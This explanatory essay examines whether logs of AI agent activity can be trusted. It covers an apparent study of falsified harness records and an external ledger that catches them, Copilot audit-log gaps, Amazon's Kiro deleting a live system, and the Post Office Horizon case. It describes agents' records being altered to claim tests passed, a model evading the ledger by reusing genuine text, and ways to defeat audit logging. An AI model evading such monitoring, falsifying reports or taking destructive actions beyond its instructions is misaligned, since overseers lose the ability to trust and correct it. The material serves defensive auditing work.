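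When a firm uses a model to review agents' logs, the model may reach the right conclusion and still misdescribe the evidence for it. The firm can easily check the description by looking up each quotation in the log, as the researchers' program did, instead of relying on the model's label.

### How often readers noticed an alteration

The researchers next made altered copies of 115 primary records, using a program that deleted an entry, reworded one or added a false one. In the first round, Claude saw the altered and original copies side by side and picked the altered one 83.7% of the time, mostly because of clumsy details such as duplicated timestamps. The researchers revised the program until that rate fell to 57.5%.

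The readers saw one copy at a time. For the human results, three people judged each copy and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Deletions flagged | Rewordings flagged | False entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
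| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records, including 18 of 20 clean SWE-agent records. Some of its false alarms came from placeholders that the researchers had inserted to shorten repetitive records. DeepSeek flagged records with deletions hardly more often than clean ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for detecting deletions.

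False alarms matter even more when tampering is rare. Suppose someone had altered 50 of 1,000 records. At the rates in the table, Gemini would flag about 43 of the altered records, but also about 400 clean ones. Claude would flag about 24 altered records and 50 clean ones. Either model might help an investigator decide which records to check first, but its flags could not support an accusation.

All the readers did better than chance, although the researchers had predicted that they would not. Stronger models might be better still at detecting edits that leave an inconsistency. But if a deletion leaves no trace in the record, no reader can detect it from the record alone, for the reason given in Zhao's same-records lemma.

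### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues therefore built a second log, which they call a ledger. It works as follows:

1. The harness sends its messages to the model through a proxy, a program that passes them on and logs them. The proxy captures the model's replies, its tool calls with their arguments, and the tool results that the harness sends back.
2. The sandbox logs the programs that run and the files that change.
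3. A separate program copies the harness's record as it grows. If someone edits the record later, it will no longer match the copy.
4. All of this goes into a database table that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. Hashes link the entries, and an outside service time-stamps the latest hash.
5. After the run, a program takes each message that the proxy logged and looks for it in the harness's record. If it is absent, the harness left something out.
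6. The program then takes each message in the harness's record and looks for it in the ledger. If it is absent, the harness invented or reworded it.

The last two steps are the comparison in both directions that accountants use to test completeness and occurrence.

The system's ledger and search for omissions take about 230 lines of code. The search for invented entries needs another 15 to 26 lines for each harness, because the program has to detect where a message begins and ends, and each harness stores messages in its own format.

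### When the harness itself falsifies the record

In the most direct test, the researchers modified aider so that it wrote a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph in which the agent said it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The agent had not rerun the tests, and the model had not written the paragraph.

A hash chain over aider's own record passed verification in all 28 runs with falsified records, because aider computed the hashes from whatever it had written. Checking those records against the ledger exposed all 28. The search for omissions found the 14 missing replies, and the reverse search found the 14 invented paragraphs. Neither search raised a false alarm on 28 honest records. The results were the same when the researchers repeated the test with stricter controls to stop aider from writing to the ledger's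 side of the database or contacting the model by another route.

This is strong evidence that the comparison works for these two kinds of falsehood, but the test was easy. It used a single harness, each record was short, and the harness produced the falsehoods in the same way every time.

The researchers also gave these records to Claude without the ledger. When they asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph every time as the agent's own statement. When they asked whether the record was faithful, Claude flagged the paragraph in all 14 cases because the record contained no test output to support it. But it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and it doubted the records with a missing reply only slightly more often, in 7 of 14 cases. Asking directly whether a record is faithful can therefore help a reader notice an unsupported claim, but it is much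 less useful for finding an omission.

### Results on altered copies

Most of the other tests used copies that the researchers altered after a run. In the same 115 altered copies that the readers saw, the two searches found 98 alterations, as many as Gemini found. But the comparison favours the ledger, because the researchers wrote the rules for splitting up the records while they could see these copies, and they counted a finding only if the program reported it in the altered copy and not in the original.

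Later tests used new records and read each one on its own. The table also includes the modified aider runs.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its record during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | Between 1 and 37 of 115 |
| Three harnesses driven by GPT-5.5, with rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
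| The other two harnesses driven by GPT-5.5, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 109 alterations were all 28 rewordings, 43 of 44 deletions and 38 of 43 false entries. For the tests with GPT-5.5, the researchers published a fingerprint of their rules before the first run, so they could not adjust the rules to fit the results. However, the figure of 52 includes one later correction, because the scoring program they had registered could not read opencode's exported database properly and would have given 47.

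The program missed two of the 66 alterations. One of them changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last test result of a run, an entry that a dishonest operator might well want to change. The run ended before the harness sent this result to the model, so the result never passed through the proxy and the program had nothing to compare it with.

A similar problem arises if the harness gives false information to the model as well as the record. The researchers modified mini-swe-agent so that it reported a failed test as a pass to both. The messages matched, but both were false. The sandbox could still detect the false report, because a program returns a code to the operating system when it finishes, and a failed test returns a different code from a successful one. A check of these codes caught the false report in all 11 runs in which it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

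Another model that knew the rules tried to evade the ledger. It never succeeded with invented text, but it could evade the ledger by reusing genuine text until the researchers tightened a rule. More ordinary differences between the two logs were harder to handle.

### How many false alarms?

The program raised either 1 or 37 false alarms on the 115 clean DeepSeek records, depending on which exceptions it was allowed to make. A harness can legitimately record messages that never reach the model. For example, when an agent finishes its task, SWE-agent records the result of the final "submit" command but sends no further request to the model that could include it. Without an exception, the reverse search would report that result as invented.

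The researchers dealt with such cases by exempting entries based on their position or form, not their wording. They had named three of the seven types of exemption before reading any of these 115 records. With only those three, the program wrongly flagged 37 clean records, 27 of them from SWE-agent, but with all seven it wrongly flagged only one.

The researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the errors, so the lower figure is not a fair estimate of how the program would perform on an unfamiliar harness. False alarms there could initially be as common as the higher figure suggests. The later tests with GPT-5.5 are better evidence of how the program performs once someone has learned how a harness behaves. In those tests, every rule and exemption was fixed in advance, and the program flagged none of the 140 clean records.

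A program could also avoid false alarms by accepting almost anything. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a run of a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

These counts exclude messages that were missing even though nobody had tampered with the record. The search for missing messages also correctly reported gaps in 17 of the 115 clean DeepSeek records and 15 of the first 84 with GPT-5.5, including many of the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. An auditor can use a mismatch to decide which entry to investigate, but cannot tell from it whether someone concealed something or the software failed. A firm that introduced such a ledger would probably find many software faults before it found any fraud.

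Giving the ledger to the model readers helped much less than having a program compare the logs. Their success at naming faults changed by at most about two percentage points. The share of their quotations from outside the harness rose by 12 points for Claude and by 5 points for each of the others.

### The model provider's copy

Even with the ledger, an outsider must rely on the operator, who runs both the harness and the proxy and could falsify both logs. The company that serves the model may hold a third record. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched the proxy's log exactly. An operator who falsified both logs would also have had to make OpenAI's copies match.

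For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI's service returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but there was no outside record of the other 158 calls.

The operator largely decides whether such copies exist. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, customers can retrieve a call only if they asked OpenAI to store it when they made it. MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::chat completions completion id*, a programmers' reference, explains that customers can also delete stored calls. OpenAI's *Your data* describes an option called Zero Data Retention, under which the company ignores requests to store these calls. Without this option, OpenAI stores responses from one of its main interfaces for 30 days by default. The researchers collected their copies within 24 hours, but a client who disputed the press email several months later might find no copy.

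A provider's copy would also cover only part of the event. It could show that the model issued a call to send an attachment to press@example.net, but its only evidence that the mail tool sent the attachment would be whatever result the harness returned to the model.

### Storage and speed

Storage should not prevent a firm from keeping a ledger. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the information the ledger needed took up 1.08 times as much space as the harness's own record, mostly because it included a copy of that record. The researchers' version used 2.78 times as much, even after compression. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent rewrite their whole record after every step, and the copying program saved each new version in full. Before compression, the saved copies of the three harnesses' records came to 7.61 times the size of the records. Saving only the new part each time would have reduced this to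 1.95 times. The proxy added a median of about one millisecond to each call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

Maintenance may be the greater burden. Someone would have to update the rules whenever a developer changed how a harness stores its messages, because accurate records could otherwise fail the comparison.

### Short tasks, one operator and no approvals

All the agents worked on small coding tasks for a few minutes. The two logs would have more chances to differ for harmless reasons if agents worked for days, condensed their own history or divided a job among many other agents. Some of these differences appeared even in the short tests, where aider left summaries out of its record and SWE-agent dropped calls that the model made in parallel. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher on longer jobs.

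The researchers also operated everything themselves. In the primary runs, the harness and the ledger used the same database account, so a malicious harness could have added entries to the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they gave the two separate accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy. This protects the ledger from the harness, but the database owner can still remove these protections. A firm that expects disputes with clients would need someone else to run the ledger, or at least to hold regular checkpoints of it.

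The experiment also did not test whether a log can establish who authorised an action, because no person approved anything while the agents worked. Cline and opencode ran with automatic approval, and the researchers had answered all of aider's confirmation questions in advance. Someone reading an aider record later would see questions and answers, even though nobody was at the screen when the questions came up.

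The reverse search also skips messages attributed to the user, because their authorship cannot be confirmed from the ledger. One of the five false entries it missed in the DeepSeek records was an invented user message. Suppose the harness in Alvarez's case had fabricated a reply from Alvarez agreeing to the email, stored it and sent it to the model. The proxy would have logged the same reply, and the provider would have received it too. All three records would show that the model had received the reply, but the firm would still need a grant from its authorisation server to show that Alvarez had consented.

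## Microsoft 365 Copilot: file access missing from the audit log

The harnesses that Dai and colleagues tested dropped tool calls from records of small coding jobs. In 2025 a similar omission came to light in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Copilot can find and summarise a company's documents for an employee, but until August 2025 the company's audit log sometimes didn't name the document Copilot had read.

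### What a Copilot entry contains

When an employee opens a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's online document store, the audit log records a "FileAccessed" entry under the employee's name. If Copilot reads the document for the employee, the log should record a "CopilotInteraction" entry instead. Microsoft's documentation lists what this entry contains.

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
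| User, time and place | The account, the time, and the application, such as Word or Teams |
| Context | The document, chat or meeting in which the user was working |
| Accessed resources | For each file or email: its name, location and sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, and whether the attempt succeeded |
| Messages | Identifiers for the prompt and the answer, and a flag for suspected attempts to get around Copilot's safeguards |
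| Model and plug-ins | The model's name and version, and any extensions, such as web search |

The audit entry holds identifiers for the prompt and the answer, but not their text. Microsoft keeps the text in the user's mailbox, where investigators can retrieve it with eDiscovery, a search tool for legal cases. A customer can set the audit entry and the text to expire at different times. For example, Microsoft explains how to keep the text for zero days for agents built with Copilot Studio, which leaves an audit entry with identifiers for a conversation that no longer exists.

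An investigator who has only the audit log therefore depends on the list of accessed resources. In its training material, Microsoft tells administrators to search the log to confirm whether someone used a sensitive file in a Copilot prompt. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's 2026 playbook for investigators uses the listed files to work out an incident's "blast radius", or how much data it exposed.

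Even when the log works properly, its list of accessed resources needs careful reading. The main documentation says the list covers everything Copilot accessed in response to a request, whereas Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* says it covers the files Copilot used to respond. A file that Copilot opened but did not use would meet only the first definition. The overview also includes a sample entry from Word in which the list is empty, although the user had a document about elephants open. That document appears only under "context", so a search of the accessed resources would miss it.

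### How the flaw came to light

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was using Copilot to generate audit entries for a product in development. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot summarised some files, but the log did not show that it had accessed them. Korman then found that a user could deliberately cause the omission with an ordinary request. The flaw let users read files they already had permission to open without leaving the usual evidence. It did not give them access to any other files, because Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user can.

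Published accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, and *AI assistant*, a report by the German technology news site heise, also describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Most likely, the log recorded the conversation but not the file. If so, an investigator could have seen that an employee used Copilot on a particular afternoon, but not what Copilot read.

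Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July the report's status changed to "reproducing", meaning that Microsoft was trying to observe the problem for itself. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, but the report was still marked "reproducing". When Korman asked why, Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explanation. On 2 August it told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also gives 17 August as the date of the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot later that week and found that the audit entry now listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

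The problem was at least a year old. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the start-up Zenity, had already disclosed it. According to heise, he did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Anyone who heard the talk could have exploited the flaw for the next twelve months.

### Why Microsoft did not notify customers

Security teams learn about many software flaws through CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Microsoft told Korman that it would not assign one to this flaw, because it assigns them when customers must act to stay protected and this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had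 nothing to install.

Microsoft then gave a different reason, saying the promise did not apply because it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". On a call on 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers either.

Korman concedes that the refusal followed Microsoft's policy, but he objects to the policy. The catalogue's rules, which Microsoft quotes in its announcement, encourage companies to assign a number when a flaw requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone else. Korman argues that Microsoft should therefore consider what each flaw means for customers instead of excluding everything below a certain rating.

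His argument is stronger. The fix corrected future entries but could not restore missing ones, and only the customer could know whether it had relied on the incomplete log. A hospital might have used it to show who had seen patient files, or an employer might have cleared a departing employee because a search found nothing. Those customers had decisions to review, even though they had no software to update. Secrecy may have been sensible before the fix, when publicity could have helped people exploit the flaw, but that reason no longer applied by 18 August.

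Microsoft has notified customers of less serious problems with the same log. *MC720180* (Microsoft, 2024) announced that entries for Copilot's use in meetings would begin to list the meeting recording. Microsoft (2025) told customers that the log had wrongly listed an automatic policy change under a Microsoft email address instead of "Microsoft Corporation". It rated the impact as low and required no action.

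### What an empty search result shows

Suppose a firm discovers that a competitor knows the terms of a confidential contract. It suspects an employee who left in June 2025 and searches the audit log for the contract. An entry showing that Copilot read the contract for that employee is still good evidence, because the flaw left out file names but did not add false ones. If the firm finds no such entry, the value of that result depends on how often the log missed such events.

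Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that Copilot read the contract for the employee. Let *m* be the probability that the log would have missed it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that Copilot read the contract becomes

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose the firm initially sees a 20% chance that the employee used this route. If the log misses one read in a hundred, an empty search result lowers that probability to about 0.25%, low enough for most investigators to rule the route out. If the log misses half of all reads, the probability falls to 11%. If it misses all of them, the probability stays at 20%.

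The firm has no good estimate of *m* for the period before the fix. Korman found the omission by accident, so *m* was above zero even for people who weren't trying to hide anything. For someone who knew about the flaw, it could have been close to 100%. An empty result is therefore weakest as evidence about people who might have exploited the flaw, who are the people an investigation is most concerned with.

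We cannot calculate the missing rate from the log, because an entry that lists no file may mean that Copilot read nothing, or that it read something and the log omitted it. In Zhao's terms, the claim that Copilot did not read the contract is undecidable from this log.

Other records may partly answer the question. The text in the employee's mailbox, if the firm kept it, might name the contract or recognisably summarise it. Entries with no files would still indicate when the employee had used Copilot, and therefore which conversations to retrieve. Copilot's own chat history is less dependable. Korman could not go back and photograph the accidental omission because Copilot had shortened the chat.

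Most firms can no longer run this search. Microsoft keeps audit entries for 180 days by default, or for up to 365 days with a more expensive licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), so the last entries from before the fix expired in February or August 2026. Some firms will have exported copies or arranged to keep the entries for longer, but nothing in those entries indicates that files may be missing from them.

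### A record made where the file is stored

The log named or omitted a file depending on how Copilot presented its answer. This suggests that the software compiled the list of files while preparing the answer, or from the answer itself, rather than recording each file as Copilot read it.

An entry written by the storage system would not have this weakness, because the system must deliver a document before Copilot can use it to write an answer. If the storage system logs each delivery as it happens, nothing the user asks for or the model writes afterwards can affect the entry. Microsoft's email system already does something similar. According to Microsoft's list of audited activities, the email system logs access when a mail program opens or synchronises messages, whatever the person then does with them.

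Storage entries show that the store delivered a file, but not that anyone read or used it. A question on Microsoft's website, *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, describes an investigation in which the log seemed to show a user accessing a set of files. The user had never opened them; the browser had fetched them in advance. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in the same question, a FileAccessed entry does not guarantee what the user intended. An assistant that scans twenty documents to answer one question would add many more entries of this sort. If an assistant works from a search index or a saved copy, the store may have no delivery to log.

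Fuller records can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand any file the records show Copilot consulted, even briefly, because it might be relevant.

Korman thinks Microsoft is right to log Copilot's access separately, since it would be odd to record the employee as having opened the file. A storage entry could keep that distinction by naming both the employee and Copilot. The firm would then have one record of the files retrieved from storage and another of the conversation in which Copilot used them. If the two records shared an identifier, a program could look for files that appear only in the storage record. That check would have exposed this flaw without anyone having to find it by chance.

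### Gaps and changes since the fix

On 29 August 2025, less than two weeks after the fix, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found another gap. It affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how they created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours for the log to catch up and then searched it. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged had left no entry:

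- changing how users sign in to the agent;
- changing where the agent's conversations are logged;
- sharing the agent with other users;
- publishing a new version.

These omissions were more serious in combination. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log and extracted its data from outside the company. The audit log would not have recorded the changes to the agent. It also would not have recorded the conversations, because Copilot interaction entries require a signed-in user.

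Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too, and by early October it had fixed all four omissions. But in November, Datadog found that the log was again missing changes to sign-in settings and conversation logging. When Datadog published its findings in March 2026, the log was recording these changes only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers had not been able to reproduce the problem.

An intermittent gap is harder to allow for than a constant one, because a successful test today does not show that the log was working last week. A firm that repeated Datadog's test regularly could estimate how often the log misses ordinary changes (*m* in the earlier calculation). The estimate would not cover someone who had found a reliable way to avoid the log. Datadog Security Labs recommends searching sign-in records from before the October fix to see who used Copilot Studio. This can shorten a list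 of suspects, but it can't show what any of them changed.

Some gaps are deliberate and documented. Microsoft states that Copilot Studio does not log interactions through certain channels, and it leaves many routine maintenance commands out of its email log because they would create too many entries. These gaps do less harm to an investigation, because anyone who has read the documentation knows not to draw conclusions from the missing entries.

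By February 2026, according to Topedia, Microsoft had extended the audit log to cover administrators' decisions to publish, deploy, update or remove Copilot agents. Separately, Microsoft stopped programs from directly reading the mailbox folder that holds Copilot conversations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* reports that customers can instead use an existing interface for retrieving Copilot's interaction history. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot log access now needs the interaction API* advises using that interface for routine reports, and eDiscovery when an investigator needs the full text. A firm that had written its own program to collect the conversations should check that it still works, or it may discover a failure only when it needs the evidence.

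Microsoft (2026) introduced its playbook in June by saying that investigators can use these records to understand "what data was accessed during interactions". That is true only if the entries list every file accessed. TechInformed reports that the playbook also tells investigators to look for agents that people can use without signing in, because these agents' activity may be hard to trace to a named user.

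## Actions recorded under another person's authority: Amazon's Kiro and the Post Office's Horizon

Microsoft's audit log lists Copilot's actions separately from the employee's own. If an agent instead works with a person's permissions, the log may name that person even though they did not choose the action. This possibility underlies a dispute about a service interruption in late 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The problem is older than AI agents. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, based on accounts that a contractor's staff could change without those people knowing.

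### What Kiro did

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked the interruption to Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS had launched in July 2025. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people because Amazon never published its internal report on the cause. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they also said Kiro was working on a system that customers used and chose to delete and recreate it.

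In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval before making such changes, but in this case they did not need it.

Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This explains how the deletion was possible, but not whether Kiro asked the engineer to approve it or, if so, what the request contained.

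### User error or the agent's choice

Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

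Amazon has good grounds for blaming the permissions. A role that could not delete the system would have prevented the interruption, whoever proposed the deletion, and a second reviewer might also have prevented it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is consistent with its explanation. The change also suggests that the earlier requirement for a second approval was a custom, or covered only some kinds of access.

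Companies give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust their judgement. An engineer who can delete a live system would usually know not to. If Kiro chose to delete the system when the engineer had asked for a smaller change, the misconfigured role explains why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it attempted the deletion. The term "user error" also leaves unclear who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions or known how broad they were.

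These explanations can both be true, because one is about what allowed the deletion and the other is about what chose it. Several records would help show how much each contributed.

| Record | Evidence for Amazon's explanation | Evidence that the agent's choice mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's instructions to Kiro | The engineer asked for the deletion | The engineer asked for a smaller change |
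| Kiro's requests for approval | The engineer saw a clear request to delete the system and approved it | Kiro did not ask, or described the step misleadingly |
| The history of the role | Someone had widened this role by mistake | AWS routinely gave agents roles this broad |
| Changes made under similar roles | People and agents caused failures at similar rates | Agents caused failures more often |

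An ordinary access log would be less useful because of the attribution gap: it could name the engineer even if Kiro issued the command.

On the published evidence, Amazon is probably right that better access controls would have prevented the interruption. The evidence gives much less support to its claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures in its statement.

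Outsiders also have trouble establishing how many incidents there were. The newspaper reported a second one involving an AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon went further and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the problem stayed within Amazon's internal systems, but nobody outside the company can check.

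A similar argument followed in March 2026 about outages at Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or protected a product's reputation. The document's edit history would show who removed the words and when, but might not show why.

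### How Horizon recorded a branch's transactions

Horizon is the accounting and sales system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from late 1999. It does not use AI. Fujitsu ran it for the Post Office, and it handled about 6 million transactions a day, according to the judge, Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*.

Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to count their cash and stock at the end of each trading period and enter the totals in Horizon, which compared them with its own figures. If the branch held less than Horizon's figures showed, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system.

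Nearly 600 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The judgment describes several records of what happened in a branch, to which the parties to a dispute had very unequal access.

| Record | Contents | Who had access |
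|---|---|---|
| Branch reports and logs | Individual transactions, kept for 42 days and later 60 | The subpostmaster |
| Management data | Copies of transactions in the Post Office's own systems, without a full record of keystrokes | The Post Office |
| Audit data | A full record of activity at the counter, including keystrokes | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
| Privileged-user logs | From 2009, some activity by Fujitsu staff with special access | Fujitsu |

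Fujitsu kept the audit data in a store designed so that each entry could be written only once but read many times. The Post Office's barrister argued that it would be unrealistic to "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. The judge thought this misunderstood the seal, which was there to stop people changing the data, not reading it. He accepted that the Post Office did not need the audit data for every routine correction, but could see no sensible reason to ignore it in a serious dispute. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from asking.

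A dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows how the management data could implicate the wrong person when nobody checked the audit data. A customer had paid a £76.09 telephone bill, and the management data indicated that the subpostmaster had then reversed the payment. He paid the Post Office the £76.09 but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that he had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, so similar errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

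### Entries that looked like the branch's own

The audit data could correct the management data at Lepton because it recorded what had happened at the counter. It was less helpful if someone at Fujitsu had added a transaction to the branch's accounts and made it look like a counter transaction.

Before the trial, the parties disagreed about whether a subpostmaster could recognise such an insertion. An inserted transaction might carry a counter number above 32, which would distinguish it from the branch's own. But Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said that staff could also insert transactions through the branch's counter. The Post Office's expert wrote in his first report that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's witnesses later corrected their statements and accepted Roll's account. Horizon's chief architect, giving evidence for the Post Office, confirmed that a transaction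 inserted this way would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

An investigator would therefore have needed a separate record of what Fujitsu's staff did. There were no logs of privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when these users signed in and out, but not what they did in between. The experts for both sides agreed that even the later logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access.

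Fujitsu's controls on this access were also weak. Everyone in one large support team had a role called APPSUP for many years, although internal documents said they should not have it. The experts agreed that someone with this role could do more or less anything to the data. Staff completed forms for some of their changes, but they filled in a substantial share of the forms afterwards, and the person who requested a change was often assigned to monitor it. Accountants from Ernst & Young had raised concerns about the controls by 2011.

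The claimants' expert found that staff had used the APPSUP role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. The records do not show how many of these sessions changed a branch's accounts. For any disputed transaction, the branch's records could look the same whether the subpostmaster or a Fujitsu employee had entered it. Zhao's same-records lemma implies that those records could not establish who was responsible.

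### Why intact records misled courts

An audit store preserves whatever software sends to it, including mistakes. The Post Office's expert called Horizon's store a "gold standard" because, in principle, it could contain only events that began at the counter. But a transaction that Fujitsu inserted through the counter would presumably have met that condition. The seal also didn't protect against faults in the software that produced the entries. One of these, the Dalmellington bug, was probably present from 2010 until staff discovered it in 2015. The judgment also mentions gaps and duplicate entries in the store.

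Some entries also implied consent that nobody had given. Horizon's designers deliberately left out any way to dispute a figure. A subpostmaster who disagreed with a shortfall could phone a helpline, but had to complete the accounts using Horizon's figures in order to open for the next trading period. The Post Office also sent branches more than 100,000 corrections a year, which subpostmasters had to accept before the corrections could enter the accounts. Of the disputed corrections concerning the bank Santander, 23% turned out to be wrong. A log showing that a subpostmaster had "accepted" a figure was therefore poor evidence that they agreed with it, much as Alvarez's click is poor evidence of what Alvarez understood.

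The best evidence of faults was in separate records that subpostmasters could not see. Fujitsu kept reports on individual problems and a database of known errors. In February 2006 one employee wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu disclosed another 5,000 entries from the database in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

The Post Office also argued from Horizon's general reliability. Its expert calculated that a hypothetical bug would have a two-in-a-million chance of affecting a randomly chosen branch in a given month. The judge rejected this approach, partly because the claimants had sued over unexplained shortfalls and so were not a random sample.

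Suppose theft causes an unexplained shortfall in six of every million monthly accounts, and a bug causes one in two of every million. The system is almost always right, but the bug causes two of every eight shortfalls, so a shortfall alone leaves a 25% chance that the subpostmaster is innocent. A court needs to know how often faults cause shortfalls compared with theft and other explanations, which it cannot work out from the total number of correct accounts.

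### The English presumption about computers

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those who wanted this changed, because prosecutions might fail on technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament later did so.

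Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). To challenge a computer record, a defendant must first find some evidence of a fault. In the subpostmasters' cases, Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Solicitors Journal calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive", especially in private prosecutions.

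In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on reform. The Ministry of Justice warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked correctly could delay trials, including rape trials, in which digital evidence is common. It suggested that the law might treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. That distinction seems sensible, because a text message is usually evidence of what a person wrote, while a Horizon shortfall is the result of a calculation that may be wrong.

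In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. By a further debate on 10 March, the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for subpostmasters, complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could show that a system was faulty without proper access to it.

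The Bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) show that on 12 June the committee approved amendments to its rules but had no agenda item on computer evidence. The committee also agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so new rules may not be able to abolish it, though they could probably make prosecutors disclose more about a computer system.

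Old cases show why access to information matters. Lord Beamish told the March debate that the first case involving Capture, the Post Office software that preceded Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The Post Office had said it held no information about Capture, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

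In US federal courts, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate evidence from a process or system by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. A Horizon printout could be an authentic record of what Horizon calculated even if the calculation was wrong.

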